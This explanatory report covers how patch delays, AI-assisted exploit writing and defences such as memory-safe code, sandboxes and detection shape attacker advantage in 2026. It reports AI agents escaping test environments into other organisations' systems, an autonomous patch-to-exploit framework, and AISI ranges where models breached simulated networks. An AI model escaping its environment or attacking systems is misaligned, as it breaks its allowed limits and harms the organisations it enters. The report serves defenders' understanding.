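A fix protects a machine only once it is running there. Until then, an attacker can use the flaw as an N-day without having to find it. The number of reachable machines still open to an exploit, M, therefore depends largely on this delay.

### From release to restart

When Google fixes a flaw in Chrome, the browser downloads the new version automatically and the user only has to restart it. Fixes for server software usually go through more steps. For example, the developers of PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of websites, release corrected source code, which other people then build into installable packages for each operating system. Administrators generally get these packages from their hosting company or the operating system's supplier, and *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a security notice advising them to do so. A volunteer,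 Ondřej Surý, prepared packages for an emergency release in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *PHP's Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026).

The owner then has to know which machines run the software, which is harder when PHP is hidden inside another product. The maker of that product must also release an update before the owner can install the fix.

Careful owners test an update before installing it, because it might break something they depend on. They now have far more to test. *There's only so much code* (Dontje, 2026) reports that Microsoft's monthly release fixed about 100 flaws on average before June 2026, but 975 in September and 1,415 in October. Microsoft bundles many fixes into each update, so the testing work has grown less than the number of fixes, but a larger bundle can go wrong in more ways.

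Installing a fix may not protect a machine immediately. A running program keeps using the old code in memory until it restarts, and a kernel fix usually requires restarting the whole machine. A hospital can't restart a scanner during an examination, so it waits for a quiet period.

Some machines never get the fix. Sanabria, a security analyst, points out that PHP runs in 12-year-old home routers, network storage devices and office appliances. He considers these low-risk as long as strangers can't reach them over a network. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the October release covered only the four newest version lines of PHP, and that many servers run outdated versions. Owners of websites on those servers have to move to a newer version to get the fix, which may mean rewriting parts of the website.

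### What a fix gives away

A fix shows attackers where the flaw was. In the picture program described earlier, anyone who compares the old code with the new can see which calculation was wrong and guess that a very large picture would trigger the error. Keeping the source code secret only slows attackers down, because they can compare the two compiled programs instead.

A fix reduces the need for skill at finding flaws much more than the need for skill at exploiting them, because the attacker still has to write the exploit. In Lee and Brumley's test, GPT-5.5 had the fix for every Chrome flaw but never exploited one far enough to run its own code.

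Maintainers can't keep a fix secret, because owners need to install it. Publishing it therefore starts a race between attackers writing an exploit and owners updating their machines.

### How fast each side moves

In February 2026, one group was exploiting a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software within four days of its publication, and five more groups had joined in within a week, according to Markovic (2026) in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*. An AI agent working for a security company had found the flaw, so the attackers were using the result of a defensive search.

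Two flaws in PaperCut, a program that manages office printers, followed a similar course later in the year. Attackers were already using them as zero-days in late August. Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, reports that security researchers used language models to produce working exploits within a day of publication. Four days after publication, analysts were tracking a campaign that eventually hit hundreds of organisations. Its exploits were probably written with help from a language model. In 2017, by contrast, WannaCry appeared about two months after Microsoft released its fix.

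These cases made the news, so they are a poor guide to the typical flaw, which is never seen in an attack. An owner who could predict which few flaws attackers would use could ignore nearly all the others.

Owners are often much slower. For healthcare, officials involved in the AI Cyber Challenge have cited an average of 491 days to install a fix. The same average can leave very different numbers of machines exposed. If each unpatched machine had the same chance of getting the fix every day, 94% would still be exposed after a month. If three quarters of the machines got the fix on day 30 and the rest took just over five years, the average would be the same, but only a quarter would still be exposed after the first month.

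To see how the race works, suppose that 10% of machines never get a fix and that half of the remaining unpatched machines get it every 14 days. The share still exposed after t days is:

exposed share = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5^(t/14)

The table shows the share of machines exposed when an exploit appears. The last column shows what that share would be if owners worked faster and patched half of the remaining machines every three days.

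| Exploit appears after | Half updated every 14 days | Half updated every 3 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 96% | 81% |
| 1 week | 74% | 28% |
| 1 month | 30% | 10% |

When owners are slow to update, an attacker who cuts the time needed from a month to a week can reach 2.4 times as many machines. Cutting it from a week to a day adds only another 30%, and going faster than that adds almost nothing. Extra speed helps more against owners who update quickly, where going from a week to a day nearly triples the number of machines. Anyone can attack the 10% of machines that never update, even a year later with a copied exploit.

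### Google's two reports

Google's threat analysts published figures in September 2026 that suggest attackers are making more use of N-days. The number of flaws published each month roughly doubled, from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. The number that Google rates high-risk grew 2.7-fold, from 131 to 350, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI AI Pipeline Generates 948 Linux Root Escalation Exploits in 30-Hour Run* (2026). Attackers could exploit these flaws reliably, usually on a wide scale, with no major obstacle.

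Attackers used 75 high-risk flaws in those eight months, compared with 28 in all of 2025, which is about four times as many per month. Markovic also reports that, by Google's count, attackers used an average of 8 zero-days a month in 2025 and 11 in 2026. Subtracting these averages from the monthly total of exploited flaws leaves roughly two or three N-days a month in 2025 and six or seven in 2026. The averages are rounded and the counts may not cover exactly the same flaws, but N-days seem to have grown faster than zero-days and to account for somewhat more than half of the increase in exploited flaws.

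Google's analysts think attackers may be using AI to study fixes and announcements because that is easier than finding new flaws. The figures are consistent with this, but they don't show how the attackers worked. Attackers may also have had more useful flaws to choose from. Half of the flaws that Google thinks AI discovered let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of other flaws. The analysts attribute much of this difference to researchers using AI agents to examine the most sensitive software.

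In November, Google reported more direct evidence. Its analysts had found a framework called exploit_agent on a server that its operator had left exposed to the internet. According to Riley, the framework used several language models to compare the code of popular web applications before and after each fix. When it identified a likely flaw, it wrote an exploit and ran it, with no human involved. Google had said in its previous report, two months earlier, that its analysts had not yet seen a fully automatic attack system used against real targets.

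The server also held data stolen from victims, so the operator had certainly broken into some systems. But it held scripts for guessing passwords too, so the operator may not always have used the framework's exploits. The operator seemed most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Google adds that AI systems left to run freely leave a lot of traces, which for now makes them easier to detect.

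A system like this removes a practical protection that owners used to have. At August's rate, about 350 new flaws become public every day, far more than a person could study, so many N-days went unexploited only because nobody had studied them. A program that reads every fix is limited only by its computing budget.

### The PHP emergency

This race was unusually public in October 2026 for two flaws in PHP, together known as PHP2Shell. Under certain conditions, the flaws let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in, according to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026).

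Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, writes that researchers found several worrying PHP bugs in 2024, but nobody fixed them because they seemed impossible to exploit. The bugs were more than a decade old. In 2026 the security firm Calif built working exploits with the help of AI while auditing PHP as part of OpenAI's Patch the Planet project (Barnes, 2026, *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*). A judgement that a flaw is harmless can therefore become wrong when the available skill improves.

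The PHP Foundation spent months arranging for the largest web hosts to get the fix before its public release on 21 October. But on 17 October, an Amazon decoy server recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws. Amazon couldn't tell how the attacker had learned about them. The flaws' CVE numbers then began circulating online, and PHP brought its release forward. Gooding (2026) reports in *PHP Foundation Says Chainguard Broke Security Embargo Ahead of Emergency Patches* that the Foundation accused Chainguard, a company that supplies secured software packages, of breaking the embargo.

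Cloudflare counted thousands of attempted attacks on its network in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the next 45 minutes, and millions by the following day. Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell 'more complicated than expected to exploit', BSI says* that Japanese banks and airlines took services offline. Shutting down a machine protects it immediately, even without a fix, but its owner can't use it.

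By 26 October, there were no reports of the expected mass exploitation, although one laboratory's decoys had received over 50,000 attack requests from more than 600 addresses, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. A researcher at the AI company Perplexity recorded 35 successful attacks on a decoy, but he had deliberately set it up to make the attack easy, so this showed only that some attackers had exploits that could work.

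The early access for large hosts probably helped. One of them, DreamHost, announced that it had applied the fix across its whole network. Whittaker concludes that the embargo largely held, despite the leaks. The two accounts are compatible if the leaks mostly revealed the flaws' existence and a few details, and hardly anyone obtained a working exploit.

The flaws were also hard to exploit. The vice-president of Germany's cybersecurity agency said his staff had expected attackers to move much faster. Tsai quotes one explanation, that the attack works on a quiet test server but other visitors' requests disrupt it on a busy one. Skilled teams could overcome this. One security startup said it had built an exploit in less than a day, and Trail of Bits said its exploit worked on busy servers with standard settings. Trail of Bits and Calif kept their exploits private, and as far as Sanabria could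 tell on 26 October, none of the public ones worked.

In November, the security company Dream reported that an apparently Chinese campaign, assisted by AI, had taken full control of 25 servers. The attackers had combined PHP2Shell with a local privilege escalation in the kernel. Dream had found the evidence on 25 October, so some break-ins had already happened when others were reporting none. The 25 servers are a tiny fraction of the millions that lacked the fix.

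Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* that PHP's developers fixed seven more critical flaws on 19 November, one of which existed because an earlier PHP2Shell fix was incomplete. Owners who had rushed to update in October had to update again.

In December, *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) was still asking whether the industry had overreacted. The outcome can't settle that, because the shutdowns and hurried updates may have prevented break-ins. But the outcome does show that a hard-to-write exploit can give owners time even after the flaw is public. On the slower curve in the table, delaying a reliable exploit from one day to one month would protect about two thirds of the machines an attacker could otherwise have reached.

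### What N-days do to the returns to skill

Suppose an expert finds ten zero-days in a year and a novice finds one. Each zero-day is in a different product, every product runs on the same number of machines, and both attackers can exploit whatever they find. The expert can then reach ten times as many machines as the novice.

Now suppose both can also use 50 published flaws in other products, each still unpatched on 30% of machines. To each attacker, these are worth as much as 15 zero-days. The expert now has the equivalent of 25 zero-days and the novice 16, so the expert goes from having 10 times as many as the novice to 1.6 times as many. Their combined total rises from 11 to 41. N-days therefore make attacks much more harmful overall, but reduce the reward for being unusually good at finding flaws.

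Skill at writing exploits can preserve the expert's lead. If the novice can exploit only one flaw in five, the expert leads by a factor of 7.8. PHP2Shell was in roughly this state in late October, when a few skilled teams had good exploits and everyone else had poor ones. But if somebody publishes reliable exploits for all 50 N-days, the lead falls back to a factor of 1.6. A system like exploit_agent could have much the same effect, since its user needs neither kind of skill.

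Finding new flaws still gives an attacker an advantage against owners who update quickly. If only 3% of machines were still open to each N-day, the published flaws would be worth 1.5 zero-days to each attacker. If both attackers could exploit every flaw, the expert would have 4.6 times as much to use as the other attacker, though their combined total would fall from the equivalent of 41 zero-days to 14. N-days are nearly useless against a bank that installs every important fix within hours, so an attacker who wants to get in through a software flaw will usually need a zero-day.

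## Defences that limit what an exploit gains

Updates can't protect a machine from a zero-day, but other defences work even when no defender knows about the flaw. They prevent whole classes of error or limit what an attacker can do after getting in.

### Languages that rule out memory errors

Most operating systems and browsers are written largely in C and C++, which rely on the programmer to make sure that a program never writes outside its allotted memory. In memory-safe languages such as Rust, the compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, rejects many dangerous uses of memory, and the finished program checks others as it runs. In a Rust version of the picture program described earlier, the multiplication could still give the wrong size. The program would then stop when it tried to write past the end of the buffer, so an attacker could crash it but not take it over.

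From about 2019, Google wrote a growing share of Android's new code in memory-safe languages and left most of the old C and C++ in place. By Google's count, memory errors made up 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019, 24% in 2024 and under 20% in 2025. The number of memory errors also fell, from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022, so the share did not fall only because other flaws became more common.

This happened without a wholesale rewrite because most of the memory errors people found were in recent code. Google estimated that five-year-old code had 3.4 to 7.4 times fewer flaws per line than new code. But AI models have since found flaws in OpenBSD that were more than 20 years old, so old C code may be less safe than its record suggests.

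In November 2025, Google reported that its staff had found one memory-safety flaw in Android's Rust code, which was about five million lines long, and that they had found it before release. That is 0.2 flaws per million lines, compared with roughly 1,000 per million in Google's older C and C++. The comparison somewhat favours Rust because people have had much longer to search the older code, but that could hardly explain a difference of several thousand times.

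Memory-safe languages reduce expected access by lowering F, the number of flaws. A skilled searcher can still look for flaws in sections of Rust code that programmers have marked "unsafe", where the compiler enforces fewer rules. Google's one flaw was in such a section. The searcher can also look for logic errors, such as Copy Fail or a payment page that charges the wrong account, which these languages don't prevent.

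### Proofs that a program is correct

Formal verification goes further. Engineers write down exactly what a program should do, then construct a computer-checked mathematical proof that the code does it. F falls to zero for the errors the proof covers.

The best-known example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel whose developers completed the main proof in 2009. The proof covered about 8,700 lines of C and took around 20 person-years, including work on the tools. DARPA later tested the kernel on an unmanned helicopter, giving testers full control of the part of the computer that handled the camera. They could crash that part but could not break out of it to interfere with the flight.

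At the same effort per line, a proof for ten million lines of Linux would take about 23,000 person-years. Automated proof-writing could greatly reduce that effort, but someone would still have to specify what all those lines should do. For now, verification suits small, critical components, such as those that isolate other programs from each other.

An attacker can get past a proof by finding a false assumption in it. The seL4 proof assumed that the processor behaved as its makers described. In January 2018, researchers published Meltdown and Spectre, two ways to read other programs' memory by exploiting shortcuts that processors take to save time. Even a program with no coding errors could leak its secrets this way. Few people can find such a weakness, but it affects a great many systems, so verification may leave the highest rewards to the most skilled attackers.

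### Containing a successful exploit

Sandboxes and virtual machines limit what an attacker gains from a working exploit. They mainly lower V, the value of each machine to the attacker, though an attacker can sometimes bypass them by chaining another exploit.

Copy Fail shows how much the type of barrier matters. Cloud companies often run many customers' programs on one computer, each in its own container. A container gives a program its own view of the files and running processes, but all the containers on a computer share one kernel. A virtual machine has its own kernel and runs on simulated hardware, so it shares much less with others on the same computer.

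The security company Bugcrowd explains that Linux shares its in-memory copies of files across the whole computer, so a change made from one container can affect all the others. It says this puts three kinds of system particularly at risk, namely platforms that run several customers' containers on a shared kernel, servers that automatically build and test code from strangers, and sandboxes in which AI agents run code. Amazon's Lambda and Fargate services were not exposed in this way because they give each customer a small virtual machine. Google's gVisor, which places a substitute kernel between a program and the real one, also prevented the attack.

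A virtual machine's own kernel may still have the flaw, but an attacker who exploits it gains control of that virtual machine only, according to the CERT Coordination Center's *Linux kernel contains local privilege escalation vulnerability (Copy Fail)* (2026). Suppose 100 customers share a computer and one of them is an attacker. Copy Fail gives the attacker access to the other 99 customers' data if they all share a kernel, but if each customer has a separate virtual machine, the attacker gains full control of only the one they rent.

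To go further, the attacker needs a flaw in the software that runs the virtual machines. In 2015 a researcher disclosed one called VENOM, an error in a simulated floppy disk drive that could let an attacker break out of several popular kinds of virtual machine. The error dated from 2004 and was still there years after most people had stopped using floppy disks.

Barriers that contain an exploit hold back weaker attackers most, as V8's sandbox did in Lee and Brumley's tests. Containment can therefore increase the returns to skill while making attacks less harmful overall.

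### Separating networks

Network separation lowers M, the number of machines an attacker can reach. If a company has 1,000 machines on one open network, an attacker who takes over one can try to attack the other 999. If the company divides them into 20 groups of 50 and blocks traffic between groups, the attacker can reach only the other 49 in that group.

The simplest such defence is to disconnect systems from the internet. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that on 1 December Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advised organisations to remove internet access from anything that doesn't need it, and to replace or disconnect internet-facing systems that nobody can patch or monitor.

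Separation is rarely complete, because people need to move data and administrators need to manage every group. An attacker can look for a permitted connection, an administrator's password or a mistake in the settings. Even disconnecting a network completely may not be enough. Stuxnet, a worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, spread on USB sticks to computers with no internet connection. It used four Windows zero-days, an unusually large number for one attack.

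### When one mistake is enough to catch the attacker

Defenders have to worry about every flaw because an attacker may need only one to get in. Once inside, though, the attacker usually has to explore the network, collect passwords, move between machines and take data out, and the defenders may need to notice only one of these steps.

If defenders have the same independent chance d of catching the attacker at each of m steps, the attacker's chance of finishing is:

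P = (1 − d)^m

| Chance of getting caught at each step | Chance of finishing 8 steps | Chance of finishing 32 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 72% |
| 5% | 66% | 19% |
| 10% | 43% | 3% |
| 20% | 17% | 0.08% |

A defender who misses nine steps out of ten will still stop 97% of 32-step attacks. Such detection lowers V in the formula for expected access, because an attacker gets little from the machine if defenders remove them quickly.

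But this is also the formula for an exploit chain, so it magnifies skill in the same way. An attacker who halves the risk at each step from 10% to 5% is 5.6 times as likely to finish a 32-step attack. If they also find a route with eight steps, they are 19 times as likely to finish as they were originally. Practising in private helps less here than with an exploit, because the attacker can copy the victim's software but not its staff or every detail of its network.

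The steps are not really independent either. An attacker with an administrator's password may look like an administrator at every step, and one who disables the monitoring software removes many chances of detection at once.

Defenders can also detect an attack without stopping it. *BlueSTAR* (2026), which proposes an automated defence system, explains that software already collects records from across a network and raises alerts, but people still decide which alerts are real and how to respond. If a company logs 50 million events a day and its software wrongly flags one in 100,000, the staff get 500 false alarms. At ten minutes each, checking them takes 83 hours of work a day, so a genuine alert can easily go unread until the attack is over.

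AI could help defenders find signs of attacks, but it was not very good at this in April 2026. Security Today (2026) reports that Simbian, a company that sells AI security tools, tested 11 language models on finding signs of attacks in realistic records and gave none a passing mark. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, found 46% of the evidence on average across types of attacker behaviour, but only 25% of the evidence that an attacker was collecting data.

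A 46% success rate is better than it sounds for a defender who needs to catch only one step of an attack. If an attack left three independent pieces of evidence, a model with that success rate would find at least one 84% of the time. This would be useful only if the model raised few false alarms.

Defenders also have to be more careful than attackers about letting AI act on its own. An attacker who accidentally crashes a server may lose only that opportunity, but an automated defence that wrongly disconnects a hospital's server causes the harm it was meant to prevent. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), the NCSC's David Chismon predicts that AI-enabled attacks will grow as automated defences struggle to keep up.

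### Attacks on simulated company networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how much of an attack AI models can complete on simulated networks called cyber ranges. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes one called The Last Ones, in which a model has to steal data from a protected database on a company's internal network. The attack has 32 steps, including finding flaws, stealing passwords and moving from machine to machine.

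In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. The next month, Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported that the best model had completed it in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three. The best model also completed a seven-step attack on a simulated industrial control system in three of ten attempts.

In a statement quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*, AISI said that its ranges had no active defenders or defensive tools, and that models were not penalised for actions that would set off alerts. This means that d in the formula was zero.

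AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with help from the security company SpecterOps and the NCSC. The range imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, describes separate corporate, management and research areas, a dedicated computer for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and protective software on the machines. AISI did not plant a way in. A model started with a network connection but no password, and had to gain administrative control of the research area's Windows systems.

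| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Besides running existing tools, the two Astra models formed hypotheses about the protected services, tested them, and built or repaired tools of their own. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. Constantin reports that Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, said "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

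The jump from no successes to success in every run is the largest a test can show. Sol's refusals probably don't explain it, because AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. GPT-6 Astra already succeeded every time, so the newer model could improve only on time and cost. It was about 2.8 times as fast and cost less than half as much.

Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines, but it had no security team, and no person or AI responded to attacks. The results are therefore good evidence that capable models can get past separation and careful settings when nobody intervenes, but almost no evidence about whether a model can stay unnoticed. A security team might have had time to act, since even the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. But a typical GPT-6.2 Astra run started at 6 p.m. on a Friday would have finished before 9:30 the next morning, and many companies have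 nobody watching during those hours.

A mistake in a router's settings also made the range easier than AISI intended. It let the models make connections that appeared to come from inside the network, so they could reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. Real companies make mistakes with routers too. AISI had turned off a Windows feature that isolates some login secrets from the rest of the system, because it did not work well in the simulation. The network was small and had no cloud services or real users. It also had no neglected old equipment, which probably made it harder to attack than many real networks.

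KBY Technologies reports that the NCSC warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But the NCSC thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could get into some British company networks, especially those that fall short of its security standards. It expected defenders could probably detect such attacks.

A better test would include an opponent. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) describes an AI defender that watches the logs and network traffic, and can block connections, stop suspicious programs, change passwords, disconnect machines or set up decoys. The defender starts with a full map of the network and its administrators' passwords, while the attacker has to discover everything. Real security teams have a similar advantage, at least if they know their own networks well. In one version, the defender also gets a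 30-minute head start.

### How real intrusions begin

The returns to rare skill also depend on how often attackers need it. The American telecoms company Verizon publishes a yearly analysis of data breaches, and the 2026 edition covers incidents between November 2024 and October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR* reports that 31% of the breaches began with an exploited flaw, up from 20% a year earlier. For the first time in the report's 19 years, exploited flaws were a more common starting point than stolen passwords.

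Mintz's *2026 Verizon Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) describes the exploited flaws as already known, so most of these attackers did not have to discover them. According to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR*, Verizon's researchers attribute the rise more to owners falling behind on patches than to attackers using AI. That fits the evidence that slow updates leave unskilled attackers many flaws to exploit.

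Stolen passwords remain important after attackers first get in. Passwork, which sells password-management software, notes that they were the starting point in 13% of the breaches Verizon studied but played some part in 39%. They may also be the main way in for ransomware attacks, where criminals lock up a victim's data and demand money. Sophos (2026), a security company, found that weaknesses in identity, which include stolen passwords, had become the most common starting point for these attacks for the first time in more than three years. Verizon's and Sophos's rankings can both be right because they cover different kinds of attack.

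Attackers who deceive people don't need a software flaw. In Verizon's 2025 report, about 16% of breaches began with phishing, in which a fraudulent message persuades someone to give away a password or open a harmful file. Sophos describes a British victim who lost hundreds of thousands of pounds on a fake AI investment platform after months of lessons and coordinated messages. The attackers needed patience and some skill at persuasion, and AI makes both easier to supply.

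Verizon's figures end in October 2025, six months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so they can't show what the newest models have changed. In September 2026, Martin reported that software makers were releasing record numbers of fixes but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. On 24 November, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

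The NCSC found that these attacks were faster and cheaper than before but exploited no new weaknesses. The attackers combined software made for authorised security testing with inexpensive open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. Their AI agents searched more thoroughly than people do and learned from failed attempts, so they could find in minutes a forgotten key or unprotected service that might once have gone unnoticed for years. The NCSC said standard security practices could have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

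The agents were also noisy and therefore easy to detect. The NCSC warned that this might change if future toolmakers put more emphasis on stealth. By the formula above, even a modest improvement could make a large difference to an attack with many steps.

AI agents also left test environments and entered other organisations' systems in 2026, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords.

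### Whether past attacks predict a more skilled attacker

All this suggests that rare skill seldom decides whether an attack succeeds. But the habits of past attackers may be a poor guide to what a far more skilled one would do. Attackers who can log in with a stolen password have no reason to use a zero-day, so the fact that basic methods were enough doesn't show what those attackers were capable of. Breach records also omit intrusions that nobody noticed, and the most skilled attackers are probably responsible for a disproportionate share of those.

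The organisations that ordinary attackers can't break into may also be the most valuable targets. Suppose that, out of 100 organisations, 60 are vulnerable to common methods and worth one unit each to an attacker, while the other 40 are well protected and worth 20 units each. An attacker who can break into all 100 reaches only 1.7 times as many organisations as an ordinary attacker, but gains about 14 times as much (860 units instead of 60).

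How much of that advantage remains depends on what happens after the attacker gets in. If the 40 well-protected organisations catch the skilled attacker before any harm is done nine times out of ten, the expected gain falls to 140 units, only 2.3 times what the ordinary attacker gets. Organisations with that much to lose are also the most likely to pay for people to watch their networks overnight, the defence Zero Energy lacked.
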